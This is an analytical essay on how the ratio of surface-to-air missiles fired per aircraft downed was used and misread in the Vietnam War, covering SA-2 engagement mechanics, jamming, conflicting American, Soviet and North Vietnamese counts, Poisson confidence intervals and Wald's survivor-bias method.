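# Missiles Fired per Aircraft Downed: Judging Who Leads Between Missiles and Countermeasures

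## How missiles and countermeasures work against each other, and what the ratio counts

Missiles per kill is the number of missiles an air defence fires divided by the number of aircraft those missiles shoot down. During the Vietnam War, American analysts used it as a rough measure of whether surface-to-air missiles (guided weapons launched from the ground) or countermeasures were ahead. Countermeasures are devices and tactics that make a missile miss or keep its crew from firing, such as radar jamming or a hard diving turn. A counter-countermeasure is a change to the missile, or to how crews use it, meant to restore its effectiveness. A rising number of missiles per kill is usually taken to mean that the aircraft are winning, and a falling number that the missiles are.

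Interpreting the ratio takes some knowledge of how the weapons work. A countermeasure can spoil an engagement at several points, and the point affects both how many missiles the crew fires and how many aircraft fall. The Soviet SA-2 is a good example because North Vietnam used it against American aircraft from July 1965 on, and for more than seven years both sides kept changing their equipment and tactics in response to each other.

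### One engagement, from search to explosion

A typical SA-2 site had two radars, several vans and six missiles on launchers, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile*. One radar searched for aircraft, and the other, which NATO named Fan Song, tracked them and guided the missiles. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, puts the search radar's range at about 100 nautical miles (185 km), roughly three times Fan Song's.

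The Fan Song radar had two trough-shaped antennas. One swept from side to side to measure the aircraft's bearing and range, and the other swept up and down to measure its elevation and, again, its range. A crew needed about 75 seconds to pick up a target, lock on and launch, and another 30 to 40 seconds to switch to a different target. The operators could watch several aircraft at once but fire at only one at a time.

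A booster rocket launched the missile and fell away after about six seconds. Equipment on the ground then steered it, a method that Barker (1994), in *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*, calls command guidance. The Fan Song radar tracked the aircraft by its radar echo and the missile by its radio beacon. A computer at the site calculated where the two paths could meet, and a separate transmitter radioed steering commands to the missile. Each correction took time to reach the missile and take effect, so the system suited slow bombers better than fighters.

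About 23 seconds after launch, when the missile was about 1,000 feet (300 m) from the predicted meeting point, a command from the ground armed the warhead. The proximity fuze, a small radar in the missile, then detonated the warhead close to the aircraft. The missile did not need to hit the aircraft, because the warhead had a lethal radius of 150 to 200 feet, according to Nalty. Nalty gives the warhead's weight as 420 pounds, while the museum gives 288. If the fuze detected no aircraft, the missile self-destructed about a minute after launch.

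Crews usually had good reason to fire more than one missile at an aircraft. They could launch at five-second intervals, and the Fan Song radar could guide up to three missiles against one target. Each missile flew for over 20 seconds, so the third was in the air before anyone knew whether the first had hit.

The SA-2's first kill over North Vietnam came on 24 July 1965. Four F-4C fighters were flying close together at 23,000 feet when a missile rose through the clouds and exploded beneath them, destroying one and damaging the other three. Nalty reports that two missiles were fired, and Barker reports three. The ratio for this engagement is therefore two or three missiles per kill, and it excludes the three damaged aircraft.

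### Countermeasures and the replies to them

The simplest defence was early warning. Fan Song crews doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and the radar began sending steering commands a few seconds after launch. Receivers in the aircraft detected both signals, and a warned pilot could make a steep climbing or diving turn that the missile could not follow. The North Vietnamese responded by tracking the aircraft with other radars while keeping Fan Song warmed up but not transmitting. When they switched it on, it transmitted at the faster rate from the start, so there was no doubling to warn the pilot.

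Jamming disrupted the radar's measurements. A noise jammer transmits on the radar's frequency and drowns out the echo. According to Barker, the operator can still see that something is at, say, ten degrees of elevation, but not how far away it is. If the jammer also varies its noise in step with the antenna's sweep, the scope shows several possible elevations instead of one. From late 1966, American fighter-bombers carried such jammers in pods slung under the aircraft. Four aircraft flying in a loose, fixed pattern reinforced one another's noise.

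The pods had limits that came straight from physics. An echo grows stronger as the aircraft approaches, and at 8 to 10 nautical miles from the site the radar "burned through" the noise of an aircraft with two pods. In a steep turn the strongest part of the jamming signal pointed away from the radar. And the jamming was itself a bright radio source, so crews learned to aim at it. Firing along the direction of the jamming still left the range unknown, and they got it in several ways:

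- Two or more radars some distance apart each took a bearing on the noise, and the crews read off where the lines crossed.
- Against B-52 bombers, which habitually attacked from about 35,000 feet, the height supplied the range. Distance is height divided by the sine of the elevation angle, so a bomber at that height and 30 degrees above the horizon is 70,000 feet away, or about 11.5 nautical miles.
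- A Fan Song operator could transmit for a couple of seconds to check the answer, preferably while the bomber was banking away from its target and its jamming was weakest.

All this cost the defenders some accuracy. Waiting for the turn also meant that the bomber had already dropped its bombs.

Another form of jamming sent back a false echo, so that the crew aimed at the wrong place. One type of reconnaissance aircraft carried such a device for a while, but the defenders fired so heavily at the false targets that the Air Force judged damage inevitable and replaced the device with noise jammers. A countermeasure can evidently increase the number of shots as well as reduce the number of hits. A third kind, beacon jamming, hid the missile from its own controllers, who then sent it faulty corrections. It also worked against optical aiming, which the North Vietnamese introduced in 1968. An optical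 sight needs no radar echo from the aircraft, so jamming cannot blind it, though cloud can. But the crew still has to know where its own missile is, and beacon jamming hides that.

Chaff is older than any of these devices. Aircraft release metal-coated strips, which return so many radar echoes that they hide whatever flies among them, but the strips drift. Planners intended 27 groups of B-52s to be surrounded by chaff while in missile range on the night of 20 December 1972. Wind broke up the chaff corridors, and only four groups were inside chaff when they released their bombs and turned. The six bombers that missiles shot down that night were 5 to 10 nautical miles from the nearest concentration of chaff.

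Finally, aircraft attacked the radars. The Shrike missile homed on a radar's transmissions, so operators learned to switch off when they saw one coming, or to transmit for three minutes or less instead of ten or twelve. The Shrike did badly at destroying radars. From April through September 1972, Air Force crews launched 908 Shrikes and similar missiles for 3 confirmed and 96 possible hits, but Nalty also reports that they forced 185 active fire-control radars off the air. When a missile crew shuts down its radar after firing, it wastes the missile in flight and raises the number of missiles fired per kill. If the crew shuts down before launching, the ratio may not change, because the count loses both a missile and a possible kill.

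### From missiles per kill to the chance of a kill

Write M for the missiles fired and K for the aircraft they destroyed. Then missiles per kill is

R = M / K

and the kill probability per missile is p = K / M = 1/R. If R is 18, then p is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

Inverting the ratio always gives the correct kill probability for past firings, provided that all the missiles and all the kills are added up first. Averaging separate ratios gives the wrong answer, as the first three nights of the B-52 campaign of December 1972 show. North Vietnamese crews fired 164 missiles and shot down three bombers on the first night, fired 182 and shot down none on the second, and fired 221 and shot down six on the third. The first and third nights give ratios of 55 and 37, which average 46. The second night drops out of the average because a night with no kills has no ratio. Over all three nights, the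 crews fired 567 missiles and shot down nine bombers, which is 63 missiles per kill and a kill probability of 1.6 percent. Inverting the average of 46 would give 2.2 percent.

If R is the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed, 1/R predicts the next missile's chance of a kill only when the next shot resembles the shots in the count. Suppose crews fired 50 missiles at aircraft without jammers, each with a 10 percent chance of a kill, and 50 at aircraft with jammers, each with a 1 percent chance. They would expect 5.5 kills from 100 missiles, so R would be about 18 and 1/R would be 5.5 percent, although no missile had that chance. If every aircraft carries a jammer next month, 1/R will overstate the danger more than fivefold.

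Crews fire salvos, so the chance that matters to a pilot is the chance that the whole engagement succeeds. If each of n missiles has an independent chance p, all of them miss with probability (1-p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 - (1-p)^n.

If R, the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed, is 18, an aircraft fired on with three missiles has a 1 - (17/18)^3 chance of being downed, or about 16 percent. The chance is 8 percent if R is 35 and 5 percent if R is 60.

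Putting 1/R into this formula understates an engagement's chance of success when crews fire salvos. K/M estimates p if a crew fires one missile, watches the result and stops after a kill, but SA-2 crews often could not wait. Suppose every engagement in the record used three missiles. Eighteen missiles per kill then means one kill in six engagements, a success rate of 16.7 percent by direct count, against 15.8 percent from the formula. The gap arises because the ratio counts missiles as failures even when they arrived after another in the salvo had already destroyed the aircraft. The gap is small here, but at R = 3 the direct count gives 100 percent and the formula gives 70 percent.

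The bigger worry is that missiles in one salvo don't hit or miss independently, because they share a radar, a computer and an operator. When jamming corrupts the track, all three missiles in a salvo are likely to miss, so firing three gains little over firing one. The first missile could also make the next more likely to hit, if dodging it forces the pilot into a steep turn that weakens his jamming just as the next one arrives. Where the record lists engagements, counting the successful ones directly is safer than calculating their number from R.

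### What it means to lead

People who ask which side is ahead may have any of three things in mind, and R bears on each of them differently.

"Who leads" may mean which side can better bear its current losses. In the eleven nights of bombing in December 1972, missile crews fired 882 missiles and destroyed 15 of the 207 B-52s in the theatre, or about 59 missiles per B-52. They fired 567 in the first three nights and 315 in the other eight, and Nalty concludes that they were running out. To judge which side was closer to having to stop, one needs to know the stocks, the rate of resupply and the losses each government would accept, and R measures none of these. It also leaves out effects short of a lost aircraft. As Werrell (2005) observes in *Archie to SAM*, air defences also force airmen to change their methods and pay more for each operation.

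Or they may mean which device has the larger effect. This is a causal question about how much a pod lowers a missile's chance of a kill when targets, crews and weather stay the same. A change in R measures that effect only if nothing else changed along with the pod.

The remaining sense of leading is adapting faster, measured by the time between one side's change and the other's response. American pods became standard equipment early in 1967. That November, missiles shot down eight aircraft in four days despite the pods. Some radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the jamming, and aircraft flying close together to bomb accurately had made their jamming noise easier to aim at. The Americans immediately ordered the pods retuned and the formations spread out. Barker compares this with the radar war against German submarines in 1942 and 1943, and finds that neither side held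 a permanent advantage there. In such a contest, one month's ratio may reflect little more than which side adapted most recently.

The ratio is still appealing because it is easy to calculate and state. Launches and losses both appear in routine reports, so a staff officer can recalculate it every month. William Rambo, who directed an electronics laboratory at Stanford, could tell the Air Force's scientific advisers in one sentence that the North Vietnamese had needed 35 missiles per kill before the pods and 60 after.

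The ratio also seems not to depend on how many aircraft fly. If the attackers send twice as many aircraft and the crews fire twice as many missiles with the same accuracy, M and K both double and R stays the same, while a count of losses alone would make the attackers' position look twice as bad. But the risk to a pilot is losses per sortie (one flight by one aircraft), which equals missiles fired per sortie divided by R. Sixty missiles fired against 1,000 sorties at R = 30 bring down two aircraft. If the defenders fire 120 missiles at the next 1,000 sorties and R rises to 60, they still shoot down two.

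## Computing missiles per kill from the Vietnam records

For Vietnam, the counts of missiles fired and aircraft shot down usually come from American records, in which airmen reported the launches they saw and the services listed the aircraft they lost. Werrell gives the ratio for each year of Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965 and wound down in the spring of 1968. The defenders fired almost 18 missiles per aircraft downed in 1965, 35 in 1966, 57 in 1967 and 107 in 1968. The kill probability per missile therefore fell from about 5.6 percent to 0.9 percent.

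Werrell also gives totals up to the end of March 1968. American airmen observed between 5,366 and 6,037 launches, and the missiles downed between 115 and 128 aircraft. Dividing the fewest launches by the most losses gives the lowest possible ratio, 5,366 / 128 = 42, and dividing the most launches by the fewest losses gives the highest, 6,037 / 115 = 52. If the two low counts belong together and the two high counts belong together, both pairs give a ratio of about 47. Averaging the four yearly ratios instead of pooling the counts gives 54, which is above the range of 42 to 52.

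Werrell attributes the yearly ratios to *Air Power in Three Wars* (1978) by General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force during the war. He attributes the totals to three staff studies by the Pacific Fleet (October 1968), Tactical Air Command (1974) and the Center for Naval Analyses (1976). All four sources are American, and Werrell acknowledged in *Archie, Flak, AAA, and SAM* (1988), the first edition of his history, that his account of Vietnam drew mainly on one side's material.

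### Two series for the same four years

A second set of yearly figures includes the launches and losses behind each ratio. Izzy1 posted them in *US Aircraft Losses over Vietnam*, a thread on a defence forum, and credited them to Colonel Harry Summers's *Vietnam War Almanac* (1985).

| Year | Missiles per kill (Momyer, via Werrell) | Launches (attributed to Summers) | Aircraft lost (attributed to Summers) | Missiles per kill (from the two columns to the left) |
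|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | almost 18 | 194 | 11 | 18 |
| 1966 | 35 | 1,966 | 31 | 63 |
| 1967 | 57 | 3,202 | 96 | 33 |
| 1968 | 107 | 322 | 3 | 107 |

The two series agree for 1965 and 1968 but not for 1966 and 1967. From 1966 to 1967, missiles per kill rose by more than half in Momyer's series but fell by almost half in the series attributed to Summers. The jamming pods became standard early in 1967, so the two series support opposite conclusions about whether the pods worked.

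Copying errors are the most likely explanation. The two series probably come from one table, because their ratios match in both end years, at 18 and 107. If so, changing one digit in the 1967 entry, from 96 losses to 56, gives 3,202 / 56 ≈ 57, which is Momyer's figure. Other evidence also suggests that 96 is too high. With 96 losses in 1967, the four years add up to 141 aircraft, well above Werrell's maximum of 128. A tally of confirmed American losses by aircraft type has 62 aircraft lost to surface-to-air missiles in 1967, which is much closer to 56 than to 96.

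The 1966 entry also looks like a slip. It lists 1,966 launches for 1966, so somebody may have typed the year in place of the number. If the original was 1,096, the ratio is 1,096 / 31 = 35, which again matches Momyer's exactly. The post also gives a hit rate of 1.2 percent for 1966, but 31 hits from 1,966 launches is 1.6 percent, so at least one of its 1966 figures is wrong.

But the original table's figure of 1,096 missiles fired in 1966 looks too low. Werrell reports an average of 270 launches a month from July 1966 through October 1967, or about 4,300 in sixteen months. If the 1967 total of 3,202 is right, roughly 2,800 to 2,900 of those launches fell in the first ten months of 1967, which leaves 1,400 to 1,500 for the second half of 1966. Werrell gives a rate of about 30 a month for the early period. Adding the first half of 1966 at that rate brings the year's total to around 1,600 or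 1,700.

The number of aircraft lost in 1966 is less doubtful, because the tally by aircraft type lists 35 and the post lists 31. With these losses, Werrell's own monthly rates give a 1966 ratio of between 45 and 55 missiles per kill, higher than the 35 he quotes from Momyer. For 1967, the same tally lists 62 losses, which gives a ratio of 52. On these figures, missiles per kill hardly changed between the two years.

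This reconstruction uses rounded averages and could be off by a good deal. It does show that the claim the Air Force's scientific advisers heard, 35 missiles per kill before the pods and 60 after, depends on a low launch count for 1966. Anyone who needs the figure for an argument should check whether Momyer's page and the Pacific Fleet study each count every launch or only some of them.

### How much a few kills can show

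Even with perfect records, the ratio is uncertain when there are few kills. If crews fired another 322 missiles under the same conditions, they might down one aircraft or six instead of three, just by chance.

Statisticians often treat the number of such rare events as a Poisson variable. If the average number of kills to be expected is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k kills is

e^(-μ) μ^k / k!

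An exact 95 percent interval for μ contains the averages compatible with the K observed kills. Its lower limit is the μ at which K or more kills would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the μ at which K or fewer would. Dividing the number of missiles by each limit gives a range for missiles per kill.

For three kills the limits are 0.619 and 8.77, so the 322 missiles fired in 1968 are compatible with anything from 322 / 8.77 = 37 to 322 / 0.619 = 520 missiles per kill. The published figure of 107 is reliable to barely one significant digit. For the eleven kills of 1965 the limits are 5.49 and 19.7, so 194 missiles give a range of about 10 to 35 missiles per kill.

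The ranges for 1965 and 1968 don't overlap. If a missile's chance of a kill had been the same in both years, there would have been only about a 0.2 percent chance of at least eleven of the fourteen kills falling in 1965. The SA-2 very probably did become less effective per missile fired, but the size of the decline is far less certain.

The 1966 and 1967 records include enough kills to narrow the ranges, but the problem is the entries themselves. The table below shows the results of applying the same method to three readings of the series attributed to Summers.

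| Reading of the figures | 1966 missiles per kill (95% range) | 1967 missiles per kill (95% range) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | 63 (45 to 93) | 33 (27 to 41) | Clear fall |
| 1967 losses corrected to 56 | 63 (45 to 93) | 57 (44 to 76) | None detectable |
| 1967 losses corrected to 56, 1966 launches to 1,096 | 35 (25 to 52) | 57 (44 to 76) | Probable rise |

The confidence intervals account for chance variation in the outcomes of the shots, but not for the possibility that the figures were copied incorrectly or taken from the wrong row. The posted figures produce two narrow intervals that are clearly separate, so a reader who checked only the statistics would feel safe concluding that missiles per kill had dropped sharply.

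The intervals are probably too narrow, because the Poisson calculation assumes that each kill is independent of the others. Missile losses tend to bunch, since one new radar or one badly flown formation can lead to the loss of several aircraft in a few days. Monthly counts therefore vary more than they would if kills were independent.

A run of misses can also be due to chance. On the second night of the B-52 raids of December 1972, 182 missiles downed no bombers. At the three-night average of 63 missiles per bomber downed, there was a 6 percent chance that all 182 would miss, even if neither side had changed its equipment or tactics.

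### The same missile against different targets

The figures so far pool every shot, whatever the target. The differences this hides are clearest for another weapon, the SA-7, a shoulder-launched, heat-seeking missile that reaches almost 10,000 feet. North Vietnamese forces in the South began using it in the spring of 1972. Werrell reports that between 29 April and 1 September they fired 351 at American aircraft in 221 incidents, downing 17 fixed-wing aircraft and 9 helicopters, or 13.5 missiles per kill.

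Almost no target was close to that average. It took 1.8 missiles to down a helicopter, 10 to down a slow fixed-wing aircraft and 135 to down an F-4, a fast jet fighter. A missile fired at a helicopter was about 75 times as likely to down it as one fired at an F-4.

These figures also allow a rough reconstruction of who was shot at:

- Nine helicopters at 1.8 missiles each account for about 16 missiles.
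- The figure for the F-4 must rest on a single aircraft, because two would have taken 270 missiles and, with the other kills, would have exceeded the total of 351. So 135 missiles went at F-4s.
- The other 16 fixed-wing aircraft, at 10 missiles each, account for about 160.

That adds up to 311 missiles. The remaining 40 may have been fired at other types and missed, or rounding may account for the difference. Because the F-4 figure is based on one kill, its Poisson range runs from 24 missiles per kill to more than 5,000. The data therefore show that an F-4 was much harder to hit than a helicopter, but not how much harder.

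A change in targets alone can raise the pooled ratio fivefold, even if the missile's performance against each aircraft type and the countermeasures stay the same. If crews fire 100 missiles at helicopters, 100 at slow aircraft and 100 at F-4s, they can expect about 66 kills, or 4.5 missiles per kill. If they instead fire 10, 50 and 240, they can expect about 12 kills, or 24 missiles per kill.

The pooled ratio can even fall when a countermeasure makes the missile less effective against every type of aircraft. Suppose crews fire 30 missiles at helicopters and down 15 (2 per kill), and fire 270 at F-4s and down 2 (135 per kill). The pooled ratio is 300 / 17 ≈ 18. The Americans then introduce a decoy flare that halves the missile's effectiveness against both types, while many more helicopters start flying within range. Crews now fire 200 missiles at helicopters and down 50 (4 per kill), and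 fire 270 at F-4s and down 1 (270 per kill). The ratio falls to 470 / 51 ≈ 9, which by the usual reading means the missile has pulled ahead.

The mix of targets changed in 1972, partly because of the SA-7. American pilots flew higher and faster to avoid the missile, and according to Werrell it ended the use of some slow aircraft, such as the propeller-driven A-1. As the easiest targets left the area, the overall number of missiles fired per kill would tend to rise, even though the missile was achieving what its users wanted.

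Target mix also complicates the SA-2 figures. The SA-2 suited slow bombers, but until 1972 it mostly engaged low-flying, manoeuvring fighters. The yearly ratios from 1965 to 1968 therefore measure its performance against targets it was not meant for.

Missiles per kill could differ even between models of the same bomber. The B-52D and the later B-52G both flew over Hanoi in December 1972, and only half of the G models had upgraded jamming equipment. On the first three nights, according to Werrell, North Vietnamese crews fired more missiles at the D models, yet five of the nine bombers they shot down were G models. A separate ratio for each model would have been more informative than the combined one, but calculating it would have required a record of which bomber each missile was fired at.

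### The campaigns of 1972

The United States resumed large-scale bombing of the north in 1972. Linebacker I ran through the summer and into October, and in Linebacker II, in December, B-52s attacked Hanoi and Haiphong. For Linebacker I, Werrell gives 2,750 SA-2s fired and 46 aircraft downed, or 60 missiles per kill, with a 95 percent range of 45 to 82. For Linebacker II, he gives 1,285 missiles and 18 aircraft, or 71 per kill, with a range of 45 to 120. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two rates.

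Other counts shift both figures:

- Werrell also writes that the United States lost 111 fixed-wing aircraft in combat from April through October 1972, apparently in equal proportions to guns, fighters and missiles. A third of 111 is 37, which would put Linebacker I at 74 missiles per kill instead of 60.
- Nalty's 882 missiles for the December campaign, or 59 per B-52 lost, are some 400 fewer than Werrell's, which make 86 per B-52. One of the two may include missiles that crews fired at the escorts and other aircraft, which would account for some of the gap.
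- The series attributed to Summers has 4,244 launches and 49 losses for 1972, or 87 missiles per kill. Werrell's two campaigns alone add up to 4,035 launches and 64 losses, or 63 per kill.

The launch counts in this last comparison are closer than they seem because Werrell reports two sets of launches separately. On 17 February, 81 missiles fired near the border between the two Vietnams downed three F-4s, and in April, 46 fired around the city of Vinh downed a B-52. Adding these brings his total to 4,162, within 2 percent of the other series. The two sources differ over how many aircraft the missiles shot down.

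Analysts have similarly disagreed about aircraft losses per sortie. In a 2000 book, John T. Smith calculated that the Americans flew 650 sorties for each aircraft lost during Rolling Thunder and 555 during Linebacker I, meaning that flying had become more dangerous. White (2014), in *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker*, recalculated both rates from declassified Air Force reports and a published list of individual losses. He found 591 sorties per loss in 1967 and 777 in Linebacker I, meaning that flying had become safer.

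White's sortie counts also allow a comparison of missiles per kill with the risk to aircrew. In 1967 the Americans flew about 189,000 sorties and the defenders fired 3,202 missiles, or 1.7 per 100 sorties. In Linebacker I the Americans flew about 74,000 sorties and the defenders fired 2,750 missiles, or 3.7 per 100. The dates and areas behind these counts may not match exactly, but the contrast is large. With 56 aircraft lost to missiles in 1967 and 46 in Linebacker I, missiles per kill were almost the same, at 57 and 60. But missiles downed one aircraft per 3,400 sorties in 1967 and one per 1,600 in Linebacker I.

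The number of missiles fired per kill does not reflect two changes in the risk to pilots between 1967 and 1972. On any given flight, a pilot in 1972 was about twice as likely to be shot down by a missile, because the defenders were firing at more than twice the rate. His risk of being lost to all causes combined was about a quarter lower.

### What Hanoi and Moscow counted

North Vietnamese figures give a very different ratio. North Vietnam credited the SA-2 with downing 1,046 American aircraft, at about six missiles each. The United States counted about 205 aircraft lost to surface-to-air missiles of all types in the whole war, including some shot down by the SA-7.

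According to Soviet figures, North Vietnam received 95 SA-2 systems and 7,658 missiles. By one count, crews launched about 5,800 of these. American launch counts are much higher. The yearly series attributed to Summers gives 5,684 launches for 1965 to 1968, which is within Werrell's range, and 4,244 for 1972. These add up to 9,928. Izzy1 defended that total by putting Soviet deliveries at just over 10,000, but this would mean the North Vietnamese fired nearly every missile they received, with almost none destroyed on the ground, scrapped or left over. If the Soviet delivery figure is right, American airmen reported at least 2,200 more launches than there were missiles, perhaps because several flights reported the same launch.

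The four combinations of launches and losses show where the disagreement comes from.

| | About 200 aircraft lost (American) | 1,046 aircraft lost (North Vietnamese) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,928 launches (American) | 50 missiles per kill | 9.5 missiles per kill |
| 5,800 launches (Soviet) | 29 missiles per kill | 5.5 missiles per kill |

The American figure of 50 missiles per kill is about nine times the North Vietnamese figure of about 6. The two sides' launch counts differ by a factor of 1.7 and their loss counts by a factor of about 5, so resolving the disagreement over launches would still leave most of the gap.

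The figure of 1,046 is doubtful. It is 31 percent of 3,374, the American total for fixed-wing aircraft lost in combat over both North and South Vietnam, so it looks like a percentage applied to the other side's total rather than a count of wrecks. It is also hard to reconcile with American losses over North Vietnam, where most of the SA-2s stood. Werrell puts those losses at about 1,100 aircraft, so if missiles had downed 1,046, guns and fighters could have downed very few over the north. But the same North Vietnamese breakdown credits guns with 60 percent of all kills, and Werrell credits them with 72 percent of those over the north.

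The claims can be checked over a short period in Linebacker II, when North Vietnam claimed 81 aircraft, including 38 B-52s, and the United States acknowledged losing 27, including 15 B-52s. North Vietnam's claims were three times the acknowledged losses overall and two and a half times for the B-52s, whose losses are hard to miss because the bombers are large and few. Even if missiles had downed all 81 aircraft, Werrell's count of 1,285 launches would mean about 16 missiles per kill.

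The American loss count is therefore the better basis for the denominator, though it needs checking for aircraft it leaves out. The launch count is less reliable. The American and Soviet figures for the whole war differ by some 4,000 missiles, so with about 200 aircraft lost, the result is either 29 or 50 missiles per kill, depending on which figure is used.

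## Finding the launches, losses and crews missing from the record

Part of the disagreement over launches and losses in Vietnam arises because some events were never recorded. Airmen reported the missiles they saw, but when an unseen missile killed an airman, his squadron had to work out what had hit him. Statisticians call the resulting error survivor bias, in which a record made up mostly of those who came back, or stayed in action, misrepresents everyone who set out. The standard example concerns bombers in the Second World War, and the same arithmetic applies to missiles.

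### Wald's returning bombers

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that served the American military. In the popular story, officers wanted to armour bombers where the returning ones had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines, because bombers hit there had not returned. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this story, and Wald did not discuss where to put armour in his memoranda. But W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later confirmed that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald saw that returning aircraft were less likely to have hits on vulnerable parts.

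Wald's memoranda, written around 1943, became public as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They start from the number of aircraft a squadron sent out and the number of hits it can count on each one that returned. In Wald's invented example, 400 aircraft go out and 380 return, 320 of them without a hit.

To estimate what happened to the other 20, Wald imagined guns firing dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft without harming it. Let q be the chance of surviving one hit, and assume it is the same for every hit. An aircraft marked i times would have survived real bullets with probability q^i. So if b_i is the share of aircraft marked i times and a_i the share that returned with i real hits, then a_i = b_i q^i. If only enemy fire brings aircraft down, every unhit aircraft returns, and the shares marked at least once must add up to 1 - a_0.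 That gives one equation with one unknown:

a_1/q + a_2/q² + a_3/q³ + ... = 1 - a_0

For this squadron the right-hand side is 0.20, and the solution is q = 0.851, so one hit brings down an aircraft about 15 percent of the time. Dividing the number of aircraft that returned with j hits by q^j then estimates the total number with j hits, including the missing aircraft.

| Hits | Returned | Estimated number hit this often | Missing |
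|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The 60 damaged aircraft that came back had an average of 1.7 hits each, while the 20 missing aircraft would have had about 2.4. Anyone who studied only the aircraft that returned would underestimate how heavily the enemy was hitting the squadron.

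The result depends on the assumption that a hit doesn't make an aircraft less likely to survive the next hit. For another set of invented data, Wald assumed that each hit cut the chance of surviving the next by 10 to 20 percent. He could then give only a range for the chance of surviving a single hit, from 84 to 97 percent.

In a second example, 359 of 400 aircraft return with 202 hits between them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85. The engines make up 26.9 percent of the aircraft's area but have only 19.3 percent of the hits on returning aircraft. If hits are spread in proportion to area, the chance of surviving a hit to a given part is its share of the hits on returners divided by its share of the area, times 0.85. For the engines, that is 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61. The fuselage has 34.6 percent of the area and 38.6 percent of the hits, which gives 0.95. An engine hit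 is therefore about eight times as likely as a fuselage hit to bring the aircraft down, although the returners have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

This calculation requires knowing how hits would be distributed if none did any harm, which can't be learned from the returning aircraft. Wald derived this distribution from the areas of the parts and suggested that test firings could also establish it. He pointed out that the problem has no solution without it. For example, if every hit on the returning aircraft is in one area, either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and the damage reports fit both explanations equally well.

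### Launches nobody saw and kills credited to guns

A missile record compiled by the side under attack misses some launches and some kills. The ratio of missiles fired to aircraft downed comes out too low when launches go unseen and uncounted, and too high when a squadron attributes missile kills to gunfire or an unknown cause.

Suppose airmen report 1,000 launches and their squadrons credit missiles with 20 losses, so the recorded ratio is 50 missiles per aircraft downed. Suppose also that a fifth of all launches went unseen and that missiles caused 10 further losses. The defenders then actually fired 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250 missiles and shot down 30 aircraft, so the true ratio is about 42.

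More generally, let s be the launches reported as a fraction of those that took place, and c the missile kills credited as a fraction of those that missiles made. Then

recorded ratio = true ratio × s / c.

In the example, s is 0.8 and c is 0.67, so the recorded ratio is a fifth too high. It would be correct if s and c were equal, even if both counts were incomplete. s can also be more than 1, because several flights may report the same launch, as probably happened over North Vietnam.

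The two kinds of gap also tend to occur together. A pilot who sees a missile in time can dive or turn away from it, so the missiles nobody sees are probably the most dangerous. Suppose airmen see 900 of 1,000 missiles, and one in 100 of those downs an aircraft, compared with one in 10 of the unseen missiles. The seen missiles would then make 9 kills and the unseen ones 10, or about 53 missiles per kill overall. If the squadrons attribute the 10 losses to unseen missiles to guns instead, the record contains 900 launches and 9 kills, or 100 missiles per kill, which makes missiles look about half as effective as they are.

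A constant error has little effect on a trend. If s / c stays at 1.2 for the whole war, every year's ratio is a fifth too high, but a doubling of the true ratio still appears as a doubling. A change in the quality of reporting can distort the trend. Suppose the true ratio stays at 40 and squadrons always identify 80 percent of missile kills. In a year when airmen report 60 percent of launches, the recorded ratio is 30. The next year, aircraft carry receivers that warn of a launch, airmen report 90 percent, and the recorded ratio is 45. The receivers would appear to have saved a third of the aircraft that missiles would otherwise have shot down, even if they only improved the count. Any real effect would be added to this apparent one.

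An analyst can narrow the uncertainty about losses by examining each aircraft in turn. The height at which it was hit helps a little in telling missiles from guns. American records of SA-2 kills give heights from about 1,000 to 38,500 feet, and near the bottom of that range a gun could have done the same damage. Even great height doesn't rule out a gun. Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability*, which draws on Soviet advisers' reports about the December 1972 bombing, records that a 100-mm gun badly damaged a B-52 on the night of 24 December.

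Drenkowski and Grau credit one of the 15 B-52s lost that month to a North Vietnamese MiG-21, while Nalty credits all 15 to missiles. Leaving that bomber out raises the ratio from 59 missiles fired per B-52 downed to 63.

Some losses will remain unexplained, as a number of Israeli losses in 1973 did. It is safer to calculate the ratio twice, once without the unexplained losses and once counting them all as missile kills. With 1,000 launches, 20 known missile kills and 10 unexplained losses, the range is 33 to 50 missiles per aircraft downed. Reporting only the 50 would be correct only if missiles caused none of the unexplained losses.

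### Aircraft that landed and never flew again

If a missile damages an aircraft so badly that mechanics scrap it after it lands, its owner has lost it, but the record may not count it as a loss.

Drenkowski and Grau accuse the US Air Force of hiding aircraft losses since the Korean War. They say it doesn't always list an aircraft as lost if it lands too badly damaged to fly again. Official records for December 1972 list 15 B-52s shot down and nine damaged. Drenkowski and Grau say the Air Force told the press it had lost 17 and later told Congress 13. They add that nine B-52s reached U-Tapao, a base in Thailand, too damaged to fly again, and that nobody knows how many others returned to Guam beyond repair. They estimate total losses at 22 to 27.

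Dividing Nalty's 882 missiles by each count gives the ratios below.

| Count of B-52s lost, December 1972 | Aircraft | Missiles per B-52 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, to Congress | 13 | 68 |
| Air Force records | 15 | 59 |
| Air Force, to the press | 17 | 52 |
| Drenkowski and Grau's estimate | 22 to 27 | 40 to 33 |
| North Vietnamese high command | 34 | 26 |

So the choice of loss count can change the ratio by a factor of 2.6 for one type of aircraft over eleven nights of bombing, even with the number of missiles held fixed. But aircraft have serial numbers, so a researcher could settle most of the question by tracing each B-52 from December 1972 into 1973.

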